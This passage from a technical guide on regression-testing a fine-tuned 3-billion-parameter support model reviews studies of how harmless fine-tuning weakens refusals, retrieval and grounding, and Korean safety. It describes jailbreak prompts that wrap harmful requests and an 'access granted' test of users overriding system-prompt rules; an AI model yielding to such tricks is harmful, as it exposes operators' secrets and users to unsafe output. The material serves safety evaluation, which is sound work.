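Training on Alpaca avoids the one-letter problem because its answers are ordinary prose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used models trained on Alpaca to compare Llama Guard with SORRY-Bench's evaluator. The evaluator generally marked more answers as compliant than Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, which suggests that the models often gave safe answers without refusing. The two measures agreed better for larger models. The researchers suspect that small models' answers are harder to judge because they are less coherent, so a company with a 3-billion-parameter model has particular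 reason to use both measures.

The choice of prompts also affected the results. After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a much lower flagged rate than its parent on SORRY-Bench, but a higher one on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. A team that ran only one of these tests could have reported that the model had become safer or more dangerous, depending on which test it chose.

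The company should report results for each collection separately and decide in advance which evaluator determines whether the model passes. The second evaluator can then show where the result depends on the choice of evaluator. If the model passes under one and fails under the other, the team should read the answers the evaluators disagree on before shipping it.

### Read the answers before trusting the score

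Before looking at any safety score, the team should check that the fine-tuned model still writes coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a separate language model. For an answer of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. The researchers calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an old and small model. Among their 4-billion-parameter Qwen checkpoints, those with higher-perplexity answers tended to have higher flagged rates.

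Perplexity wouldn't catch every failure. If a support model answered every harmful request by politely asking for the order number, its answers would have low perplexity because they are fluent English. The team should also compare the length of the two models' answers and count how often the same answer appears. To measure perplexity in Korean, the team needs a model that handles Korean well, which GPT-2 doesn't.

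Labels with more than two categories help too. In the study by Cao and colleagues, two language models from different families judged whether each answer was a refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Deflection covers lectures and safe alternatives that don't give the help requested, so it would probably include the question about the order number. The judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied for LoRA models, and 93.3% of the time for fully fine-tuned ones. No human checked the labels, however, so mistakes shared by both judges could have gone unnoticed.

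The plan sets aside ten hours to read 200 answers whose verdict changed. This would miss cases like the murder example, where the guard gave both answers the same label. Reading another 50 pairs, chosen at random from those with unchanged verdicts, would take about two and a half hours and cost $125. If many of the verdicts are wrong, the team should replace the guard or the labels and score both models again.

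Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. For the company, that means placing some harmful requests inside a support conversation, for example after two ordinary messages about a parcel.

### Which harmless data does the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied which examples in harmless datasets weaken safety most. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, these were examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Later work has found a less clear pattern.

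Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models on 1,600 examples from each dataset, using three seeds. General instruction data weakened refusals far more than data for a single task. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA models trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. School maths and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

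The damage also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points, out of an eventual 22, after the first 25 of 200 training steps, which covered 200 examples. Compliance also varied by chance. Models that differed only in their random seed had rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

The company's dialogues are hard to classify. They cover a single task, as the maths problems do, but they also train the model to give friendly, helpful replies in free text, as Alpaca does. Assuming they are safe because they are narrow would be unwise, especially since Nikkumbh and colleagues found that flagged Korean answers rose after training on 1,800 harmless examples.

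The choice of examples within a single dataset can greatly affect how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in Dolly by how far each would push a model's weights towards those of a deliberately harmful model. They then trained Qwen3-8B on five subsets of 1,000 examples each. The model trained on the riskiest subset gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test questions, compared with 2.6% for the least risky subset. Training on the riskiest subset at a fifth of the original learning rate lowered the 71.3% to 13.9%.

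They also tried five existing ways of ranking examples, including two from He and colleagues, on three models and two datasets. Only 2 of the 30 rankings put the subsets in the right order. In one case, training on the examples ranked riskiest led to 9.6% harmful answers, compared with 52.2% for the middle group. The new method got 10 of 12 right, but it requires training a harmful model first. For most small teams, testing the finished model is simpler and more reliable than predicting the damage from the data.

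Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it tends to refuse can weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, by contrast, barely changed its safety scores. A team that adds answers to such harmless requests to its training data to reduce over-refusal should therefore test harmful requests again afterwards. The Alpaca result differs sharply from that of Cao and colleagues, although both studies included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The studies used different versions of the data, training settings and scoring, so teams should test their own models rather than rely on a dataset's reputation.

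### Synthetic data from one model or several

Having one model write all the training data could make the data more uniform. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how this affects safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on each of three versions of Dolly, a dataset of questions and answers. The first version had the original answers, written by people. In the second, Llama-3.1-8B wrote every answer. In the third, four models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote some of the answers.

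The safety test had 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to trick the model into answering. A larger Llama model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and, separately, for quality. In the table, "seriously harmful" means a harmfulness rating of 4 or 5.

| Who wrote the training answers | Plain requests: seriously harmful | Average quality | Jailbreaks: seriously harmful | Average quality |
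|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 4.95 | 38.0% | 4.46 |
| One model | 3.9% | 4.92 | 66.3% | 4.39 |
| Four models | 2.1% | 4.93 | 59.4% | 4.10 |
| People | 47.2% | 2.79 | 54.5% | 2.70 |

On plain requests, fine-tuning on the human answers made the model much less safe, while fine-tuning on the synthetic data had little effect. The human answers were much harder for the model to predict, with a median perplexity of 7.0 compared with 1.3 for its own answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that learning this unfamiliar text changed the model more and so eroded its safety training. This fits the control experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which a model trained on its own answers stayed much safer than models trained on the original answers.

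The jailbreak results are more worrying for users of synthetic data. Both synthetic versions raised the share of seriously harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points, even when the model had trained only on its own writing. The answers also stayed fluent, and Schaffelder and Gatt argue that clear, well-organised instructions are more dangerous than garbled ones. The company's plan contains only plain requests, so it could miss this damage. The company should add at least a few hundred jailbreak prompts.

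The evidence that four sources are safer than one is weaker. The gap on jailbreaks was 6.9 points, but the 1,120 prompts combine 40 requests with 28 jailbreak texts, so they are far from independent. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on which models generated the data. Using several small source models instead of one lowered the share of seriously harmful answers to jailbreaks from 64.1% to 39.6%, but using several of the largest source models raised it from 30.1% to 50.8%. The four source models also differ in style and safety training, so the number of sources may not explain the effect.

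The company trained its 3-billion-parameter model on data from a larger model, but Schaffelder and Gatt didn't train the 8-billion-parameter model that way. Another difference is that Dolly covers many kinds of question. Their results are a good reason to include jailbreaks in the test, but not to pay for three more data generators.

### A laboratory's own figures

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives a rare before-and-after comparison by a developer. OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss-20b to label content according to a written policy. It advises against using the resulting model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, as a chatbot, but tested its safety in chat because anyone can download it. The model has 20.9 billion parameters according to OpenAI, more than the models a small team would usually train.

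On the older and easier of two sets of disallowed requests, no category changed by more than 2 points. On the harder set, modelled on real conversations, the share of answers that weren't unsafe fell in 9 of 11 categories. The largest falls were from 74.4% to 65.7% for violent wrongdoing and from 65.6% to 58.5% for non-violent wrongdoing. The share rose from 86.6% to 96.7% for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI describes the models as generally on par, with minor degradations in some categories. The average change was only about −2 points because large gains in two categories offset much of the loss in the others.

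Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 1 to 4 points. The report doesn't give the number of prompts or any confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are real. It also has no over-refusal figures, so it is unclear whether the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests.

The biggest losses were in following the operator's instructions over the user's. In one test, the system prompt forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say it anyway. The original model resisted 63.9% of the time and the fine-tuned one 51.2%. In a similar test with instructions from the developer, the rate fell from 66.1% to 43.9%, assuming the larger model's name at the head of one column is a misprint. The company should run a test like this on its support model if the system prompt contains anything customers shouldn't see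 or unlock, such as a discount code.

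## Checking search and answers based on retrieved documents

The support model also has to answer warranty questions from the passages that the search step puts in its prompt. If an answer is wrong, the embedding model may have fetched the wrong passage, or the language model may have misused the right one.

A "retrieval leaderboard" can rank either embedding models or chat models. MTEB ranks embedding models, so its scores don't measure whether a chat model uses the passages it gets. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 113 versions of a RAG system and reports no correlation (r = −0.01) between how well the search ranked relevant documents and how faithfully the answers kept to them. That figure pools several benchmarks and could hide a correlation within some of them. Even so, the answers need to be tested even when the search score is good.

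A team that fine-tuned only its chat model can skip the search tests, because the search still returns the same passages. Fine-tuning the embedding model changes which passages the chat model receives, so a team that did this should test the search by itself and then the answers.

### Measuring search with Recall@10

Recall@10 is the share of the relevant passages that the search places among its first ten results. If $G$ is the set of relevant passages for a question and $R_{10}$ is the set of ten results, then

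$$\text{Recall@10} = \frac{|R_{10} \cap G|}{|G|}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a leaking kettle and how to send it back, and four passages in the company's documents are relevant. If the first ten results include three of them, Recall@10 is 0.75.

Hit@10 is a cruder measure that gives a question 1 point if at least one relevant passage appears in the first ten results. If the fine-tuned model found only one of the four relevant passages, Recall@10 would fall to 0.25 while Hit@10 stayed at 1. Neither measure depends on the order of those ten results, so a company that passes only three passages to its chat model should use Recall@3.

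After fine-tuning an embedding model, the team also has to recompute the vectors of all its documents. The old vectors come from the parent model, and comparing them with new question vectors would make the fine-tuned model look worse than it is.

### An embedding model trained on synthetic tasks

The most direct evidence on search comes from *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which studies an embedding model that finds skills for AI agents. A skill is a short written procedure, such as how to compute an orbital period, and an agent fetches the ones it needs from a collection of 34,396.

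The parent model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned on 13,271 examples, each pairing a task with skills that help to solve it and seven that don't. Only 157 examples were real. A language model produced the rest by rewording real tasks or inventing tasks to fit chosen skills. The data were very narrow because only 140 skills, about 0.5% of those available for training, appeared as correct answers.

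For a task $q$, a correct skill $p$ and wrong skills $n_j$, the standard form of the training goal is to minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,n_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. This moves the task's vector towards the correct skill and away from the wrong ones. Nothing in the formula preserves the distances between other texts, so searches on other subjects can get worse.

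Murtaza and colleagues tested the model on synthetic tasks and on real tasks from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench 2. They trained two versions with LoRA on all the projection matrices, and several gentler versions. The table gives Recall@10.

| Test | Tasks | Parent | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Gentler run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2,414 | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.608 |
| SkillsBench, real | 21 | 0.549 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.540 |
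| Terminal-Bench 2, real | 10 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.850 |

The rank-16 model gained 4 points on tasks like its training data, but on real tasks it lost 4 points on one benchmark and 20 on the other. A team that ran only the first kind of test would have missed these losses.

### How strong the evidence is

The 20-point loss in recall comes from three of the ten Terminal-Bench tasks. Recall fell by 1.0 on one and by 0.5 on each of two others, and didn't change on the remaining seven. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, three changes would all go in the same direction 25% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of a real loss.

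The paper's text reports a fall of 0.400 for this model, with six tasks worse and p = 0.031, but the paper's task-by-task list shows an average fall of 0.200, with three tasks worse. The two sets of numbers probably come from different training seeds. Over three seeds, the model averaged 0.583 with a standard deviation of 0.115, which matches runs scoring 0.650, 0.650 and 0.450, and 0.450 is exactly 0.400 below the parent's score. If so, the significant result comes from the worst of the three runs.

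On the 21 SkillsBench tasks, the rank-16 model did worse on seven and better on two. The 95% interval for the average change ran from −0.140 to +0.027, so this loss could also be due to chance.

The results on BEIR are much more convincing. BEIR is a collection of 18 search datasets that tests how well a model handles subjects it wasn't specifically trained on. Murtaza and colleagues picked six at random, and each has at least 300 test questions.

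| Dataset | What the search has to find | Parent | Rank 16 | Share of recall lost | Gentler run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | Counterarguments | 0.931 | 0.905 | 3% | 0.935 |
| FiQA | Answers to financial questions | 0.476 | 0.365 | 23% | 0.470 |
| NFCorpus | Medical articles | 0.162 | 0.143 | 12% | 0.165 |
| SciDocs | Related scientific papers | 0.205 | 0.150 | 27% | 0.206 |
| SciFact | Evidence about scientific claims | 0.818 | 0.798 | 2% | 0.820 |
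| Quora | Duplicate questions | 0.954 | 0.938 | 2% | 0.954 |

The rank-32 model also lost recall on all six. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, and the smallest losses might not be significant on their own, but an 11-point fall on FiQA is hard to explain by chance. The losses varied widely, and a team that checked only Quora, where the parent was already near the top, would have seen almost no loss.

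In a smaller experiment in the same paper, training on 1,669 other synthetic tasks lowered Recall@10 on 75 real tasks from 0.604 to 0.578. This result is harder to interpret because a program decided which skills counted as correct partly by drawing random scores. About three-quarters of the "correct" pairs were merely similar skills that had drawn a high enough score, so the loss may come from wrong labels as much as from narrow or machine-written data.

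### What protected the gentler runs

Murtaza and colleagues credit the better results of the gentler runs to methods for preventing forgetting. One of these methods adds a penalty for moving the vectors of the correct skills away from where the parent put them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{s \in B} \left\| f_{\theta}(s) - f_{\theta_0}(s) \right\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the training goal above, $B$ is the set of correct skills in the current batch, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the parent and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

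However, the gentler runs also used a lower rank and a quarter of the learning rate, and trained only the attention matrices. The appendix includes runs without the penalty, which can separate the effects of some of these changes. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Settings | Penalty | Synthetic | SkillsBench | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
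| Rank 32, all projections, higher rate | No | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.683 |
| Rank 32, attention only, lower rate | No | 0.614 | 0.515 | 0.817 |
| Rank 32, attention only, lower rate | Yes | 0.615 | 0.501 | 0.783 |
| Rank 8, attention only, lower rate | No | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.850 |
| Rank 8, attention only, lower rate | Yes | 0.610 | 0.539 | 0.850 |

At rank 8, the penalty made no difference to the real tasks. At rank 32, the results were slightly worse with it, though the difference was within the variation between seeds. Most of the improvement on Terminal-Bench came from training fewer matrices at a lower learning rate, and the rest came from lowering the rank. The study never varied the learning rate and the choice of matrices separately, so its results don't show which mattered more. It also tested the more gently trained models on BEIR only with a penalty or similar method, so we don't know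 whether the penalty helped there.

The lighter training runs learned the synthetic tasks at least as well as the heavier ones, so the heavier training caused damage without improving results on them.

Equivalence tests on both benchmarks supported the claim that fine-tuning did no harm on real tasks, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Terminal-Bench has only ten tasks. If fine-tuning had harmed 10% of such tasks, a sample of ten would include none of the harmed ones about 35% of the time. The stable BEIR scores are better evidence.

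Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller embedding model (149 million parameters) used to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. The model's precision on medical questions fell by 8% after six passes through a set of general questions from Quora, but rose by 4% after a single pass with a limit on the size of each update.

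That training data was real. When Gill and colleagues trained on purely synthetic medical questions instead, precision on real medical questions rose from 0.78 to 0.87. So synthetic data can help with the real task it imitates, but the paper doesn't report how this model did on other subjects.

### Choosing search tests

The company should test a fine-tuned embedding model on its own documents and on several BEIR datasets that differ from them. The 400 warranty questions in its plan can also be used to test search, because each already comes with the passage that answers it. However, people who write a question while looking at a passage tend to reuse its words, which makes the search easier than it would be with real customer questions.

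MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is broader than BEIR because it also tests classification, clustering and other uses of embeddings. Its original English search tasks came from BEIR. A company that uses embeddings only for search should look at the search tasks separately. Some parent models may have been trained on data similar to the public datasets, which may inflate their scores. Part of any drop after fine-tuning could then be the loss of that advantage.

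Recall can take fractional values, so the team should compare the models with the paired standard error or a permutation test, not McNemar's test.

### Four things the chat model has to do

After the search returns passages, the chat model needs to handle several situations. Suppose the company's warranty lasts 18 months for kettles and 12 months for toasters.

| Behaviour | Passages in the prompt | Good answer to a question about a kettle |
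|---|---|---|
| Use the right passage | Kettle warranty | 18 months |
| Ignore a wrong passage | Kettle and toaster warranties | 18 months |
| Recognise that the answer is missing | Toaster warranty only | The documents don't give the kettle's warranty |
| Add nothing unsupported | Kettle warranty, which doesn't mention postage | 18 months, with no promise of free return postage |

A model that always replied that the documents don't contain the answer would be perfect on the third behaviour and useless on the first.

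Parent models also make mistakes when answering from retrieved passages. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 71% to 59% when researchers added related but unhelpful passages, and to 56% when the passages contradicted what the model had already learned.

Studies of contradictory passages differ on what counts as a good answer. Some credit a model for following a passage that names Lyon as the capital of France, to test whether it uses the passage. Others credit it for resisting false information. For the company's questions about the kettle, the model should always follow the kettle's own warranty over its memory, however unusual the terms, and ignore the toaster's warranty. The company should test both cases, because a general change in how much the model relies on passages could improve one and harm the other.

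### Why fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore its documents

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked models of about 7 billion parameters during instruction tuning. They gave each model passages that contradicted well-known facts and counted how often it answered from the passage. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to around 35%, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving.

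Their explanation starts from a simplified one-layer model. Given a passage $c$, a subject $s$ such as "Thailand" and a relation $r$ such as "capital", its score for a possible answer $a$ is

$$z_a = \sigma_c\, v_c(a) + \sigma_s\, v_s(a) + \sigma_r\, v_r(a)$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the model's attention to each part of the input, and the $v$ terms measure how strongly each part supports answer $a$. If the passage names Bangkok, both the passage and the model's memory of Thailand support the same answer.

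Early in training, the largest errors come from examples that the model can't answer without the passage, so the updates increase $\sigma_c$. Once it can answer those, most of the remaining error comes from examples like the Bangkok one. The model can reduce that error by relying more on what it memorized about the subject, which raises $\sigma_s$ and lowers $\sigma_c$. It is then more likely to ignore a later passage that contradicts what it memorized.

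A filtering experiment supports this account. Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of the training examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the accompanying passage, and the model's reliance on passages then barely fell. Simply removing all the examples that had no passage didn't stop that reliance from falling.

Later work found that part of the loss appears only when the model is prompted with its chat template. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models of 7 to 27 billion parameters to find it. Most did worse after instruction tuning but improved when the researchers removed the chat template. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the hidden keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

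In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on instructions either with or without supporting passages. On 11 tests that supplied passages, the models trained without them scored 3.8 to 6.3 points lower on average. This result compares fine-tuned models with each other, so it doesn't show whether either kind was worse than the original model.

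If many of the company's training dialogues give customers 30 days to return an item, the model may memorise that number. It could then keep using the old limit after the company changes it to 14 days and updates its documents. Testing the model on a few passages with deliberately altered terms would reveal this.

### The closest evidence on small models

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) comes closest to the company's case. The researchers used LoRA to train Qwen3 models of five sizes on questions about law, health, economics and psychology. In one version, the training prompts contained no documents. The researchers then tested each model on new questions with eight machine-written sentences that supported either the correct answer or a wrong one.

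| Parameters | Correct with helpful passages: parent → fine-tuned | With misleading passages | With no passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60.7% → 49.7% | 15.3% → 26.9% | 23.4% → 32.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 73.9% → 68.3% | 25.0% → 32.2% | 39.7% → 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 82.2% → 81.3% | 34.6% → 40.0% | 50.0% → 55.8% |
| 8 billion | 85.6% → 83.5% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 57.9% → 57.6% |
| 14 billion | 85.4% → 86.6% | 36.9% → 43.4% | 63.5% → 64.1% |

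The two smallest models got clearly worse at using helpful passages in all four subjects. They also became harder to mislead, which suggests that they relied less on passages of either kind. The gap between scores with helpful and misleading passages shrank at every size, from 45 to 23 points in the smallest model and from 48 to 41 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

The smallest model improved by 9 points when tested without passages, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. The company's model has 3 billion parameters, which puts it between a size that lost 5.6 points with helpful passages and one that lost 0.9.

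These were multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, not machine-written dialogues, and the models didn't have to notice a missing answer or avoid unsupported claims. Tang and colleagues' programming models also got worse at questions about a supplied passage, but they had trained on a very different kind of data. There is almost no direct evidence on how narrow synthetic fine-tuning affects a small chat model's use of documents, so the company can't confidently predict its own result.

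### When the parent can barely use documents

A regression test can detect a decline only if the parent model scores high enough for its score to fall. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested instruction-tuned models without further fine-tuning for the task. Four of these models, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, answered 756 factual questions with and without a passage containing the correct answer.

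Pandey divided the questions by whether each model could answer them from memory. The figures show how often each model answered correctly when given the passage.

| Parameters | Questions it couldn't answer from memory | Questions it could |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0% | 0.0% (11 questions) |
| 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The 360-million-parameter model could not get worse on this test because it scored zero before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning halved the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to use new information, its score on the first group would fall by only 6.4 points. A model that started at 80% would fall by 40 points, which would be much easier to detect.

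These scores probably understate how well the models read. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly, apart from small differences such as capitalization, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Accepting such answers raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. The study also compressed these four models to 4 bits.

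The choice of passages is probably a bigger problem. A passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, even if it didn't answer the question. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it contained a qualifying passage for 75.6% of the questions. The best search method placed one in its first 20 results for only 22.9% of the questions. Many passages may have, for example, mentioned Denmark without stating that the Jutland Peninsula is there. A model that replied "I cannot determine" would then be right, but the study would count its reply as a failure. Pandey acknowledges that such passages may exist, and found little change after dropping the lowest-scoring 15%.

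Small models can do much better on other tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter parent in Uzunoglu and colleagues' study scored 73.9%. If the company's parent scores near zero on its warranty questions, the team should first check the passages and the scoring. If the parent really can't use the passages, the problem existed before fine-tuning.

### Training data that improves grounding

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at basing its answers on correct passages rather than false ones. Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, built 1,653 examples that each contained a correct passage, a plausible invented one and an answer based only on the correct one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80% of these for 20 steps. On the test questions, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, or from about 127 to 162 correct answers out of 165.

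The test passages came from the same dataset as the training passages. If the invented passages share a style, the model may have learned to spot that style, which wouldn't help when the wrong passage is a genuine warranty for another product. Every test question also came with a correct passage, so the test couldn't penalise a model for always giving an answer.

ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model for climate questions, kept closer to its sources after researchers removed some of its training examples. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) found that the retrieved passages initially supported only 30% of the claims in the model's answers. In one large, human-written part of the training data, the passages supported just 43% of the claims in the example answers. Those examples had trained the model to go beyond its sources. After the researchers retrained it without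 the 3,328 examples that included retrieved passages, the share of supported claims rose to 57%.

The company can check its dialogues the same way before training. If an answer promises delivery by Friday but the prompt doesn't mention Friday, the example teaches the model to invent delivery dates.

Adding documents to the training data can also make a model worse at some tasks. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained their smallest model with eight relevant sentences per question, its accuracy with helpful passages rose from 60.7% to 73.8%, but its accuracy with misleading ones fell from 15.3% to 8.9%. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training a 7-billion-parameter model to keep to its documents lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. A team that fixes one behaviour this way therefore has to rerun the rest of its tests.

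### Judging the answers

Scoring is harder than for search, because there are many ways to phrase a good answer. Thulke and colleagues had GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims and check each one against the retrieved passages. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims supported by the passages}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The answer "Your kettle has an 18-month warranty, and return postage is free" contains two claims. If the retrieved passage mentions only the warranty, the answer scores 50%, even if return postage really is free.

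A model can score better on this measure by saying less. Fine-tuning on short support dialogues may reduce the number of claims per answer, which leaves fewer chances for error. An answer can also be fully supported without addressing the question. The team should also report how many claims each model makes and whether its answers are correct. Thulke and colleagues checked only some of the judge's decisions by hand, and their further tests of the method were inconclusive.

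Bench-RAG, Lee, Lin and Tan's public test suite, uses GPT-4o to label each answer true or false for accuracy and to score it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and depth. The true-or-false labels suit a before-and-after comparison because the team can count discordant pairs, the questions whose label changes after fine-tuning.

Changes in answer format can make either kind of scoring unreliable. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that two prompts led to answers in different formats, and the scorer handled one format better than the other. As a result, the scores couldn't show how much the model relied on its documents. Fine-tuning can also change the format, which is another reason to read a sample of the answers.

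### Extending the warranty test

Under the company's plan, the model receives the correct passage with each warranty question, which tests whether it can use that passage. If a judge checks each claim in the answers, the team can also see whether the model adds anything unsupported. To test the other two behaviours, the team can ask each question twice more, once with both the correct passage and one about a similar product, and once with only the passage about the similar product.

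If the extra passages come from other questions in the set, their Korean translations already exist. Someone still has to confirm that each passage doesn't answer the question it is added to. At a minute each, 400 checks take just under seven hours and cost about $330. The 1,600 extra prompts per run, across English and Korean, add about half an hour of GPU time over the nine runs.

Each behaviour needs its own margin in each language, and any calculation that combines the three versions of a question should treat them as one group.

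## Checking every language the model will serve

Although the company's dialogues are all in English, fine-tuning on them may also change how the model behaves in Korean. Experiments on small models show that English training data can affect refusals in other languages.

### Six small models tuned in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Tagalog and Irish. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each language version. They repeated this with three seeds and trained for one or three epochs.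 Counting the six original models and 27 extra runs, they had 357 models.

The researchers gave each model SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of its training data. The benchmark's evaluator is designed for English responses, so they translated the others before scoring them.

Training Gemma-3-4B on the English data barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. After training on the Portuguese version of the same data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had.

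Ratios like "four times" need care because parent models usually comply less in other languages than in English, and the same increase gives a larger ratio when the starting rate is lower. The figures for two smaller models after one epoch show this effect.

| Model | Language of training and test | Parent complied | Fine-tuned model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% |
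| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose 2.5-fold in Hindi and 2.2-fold in English, but the English rise was larger in percentage points (35 against 25). The company sets its margins in points, which is the better choice here. The training settings were fairly aggressive. With a quarter of the LoRA scaling, the English-tuned Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1% of English requests instead of 65.5%, still well above the rate of the model it was tuned from.

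Hawkins and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-0.6B was breaking down rather than becoming safer. Its compliance with harmful requests fell, dramatically so in Hindi, but its compliance with harmless English requests fell too. When they trained models for five epochs, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models could no longer answer much of anything.

### Did safety change while ability stayed the same?

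Hawkins and colleagues conclude that safety drift is largely independent of changes in general ability. Their main evidence comes from comparing compliance with scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU. Compliance rose along with the score in some models, rose while the score fell in others, and fell while the score held steady in others.

TinyMMLU has only 100 questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) selected them so that a model's score on the full test of 14,000 could be estimated to within about 2 points on average. That is accurate enough to show a model's general level, but a before-and-after comparison has to detect small differences. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how far apart two models must be for such a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 100 questions chosen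 by the tinyBenchmarks method, the models had to be about 4 points apart on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A real loss of 2 or 3 points could easily look like no change, or even a gain. Noise of this size also weakens any correlation, so the lack of a consistent relationship is partly to be expected from such a short test.

TinyMMLU was also in English, while some of the largest safety changes were in other languages. The researchers measured perplexity in every language and found a consistent change only for Irish, but perplexity on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether a model can answer a question. In Qwen3-0.6B, safety and ability evidently did change together.

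Nikkumbh and colleagues ran a more direct test on Tiny Aya Global, their 3.35-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 1,200 one-sentence news summaries in English, Korean and Chinese. Its summaries improved clearly (a measure of overlap with a human-written summary rose from 31.2 to 39.4), but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning can therefore improve performance on the target task and still weaken refusals. However, the model's rating on general instructions also fell by 0.45 on a 7-point scale, so the decline wasn't limited to safety.

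The weaker claim that a stable knowledge score is no evidence of intact refusals holds up, and it is still useful to the company. The plan's 3,000 random MMLU-Pro questions measure ability itself much better than TinyMMLU does. Yauney and colleagues found that once a test has about 250 questions, choosing them at random works about as well as more sophisticated selection methods.

### Korean answers got worse without Korean training data

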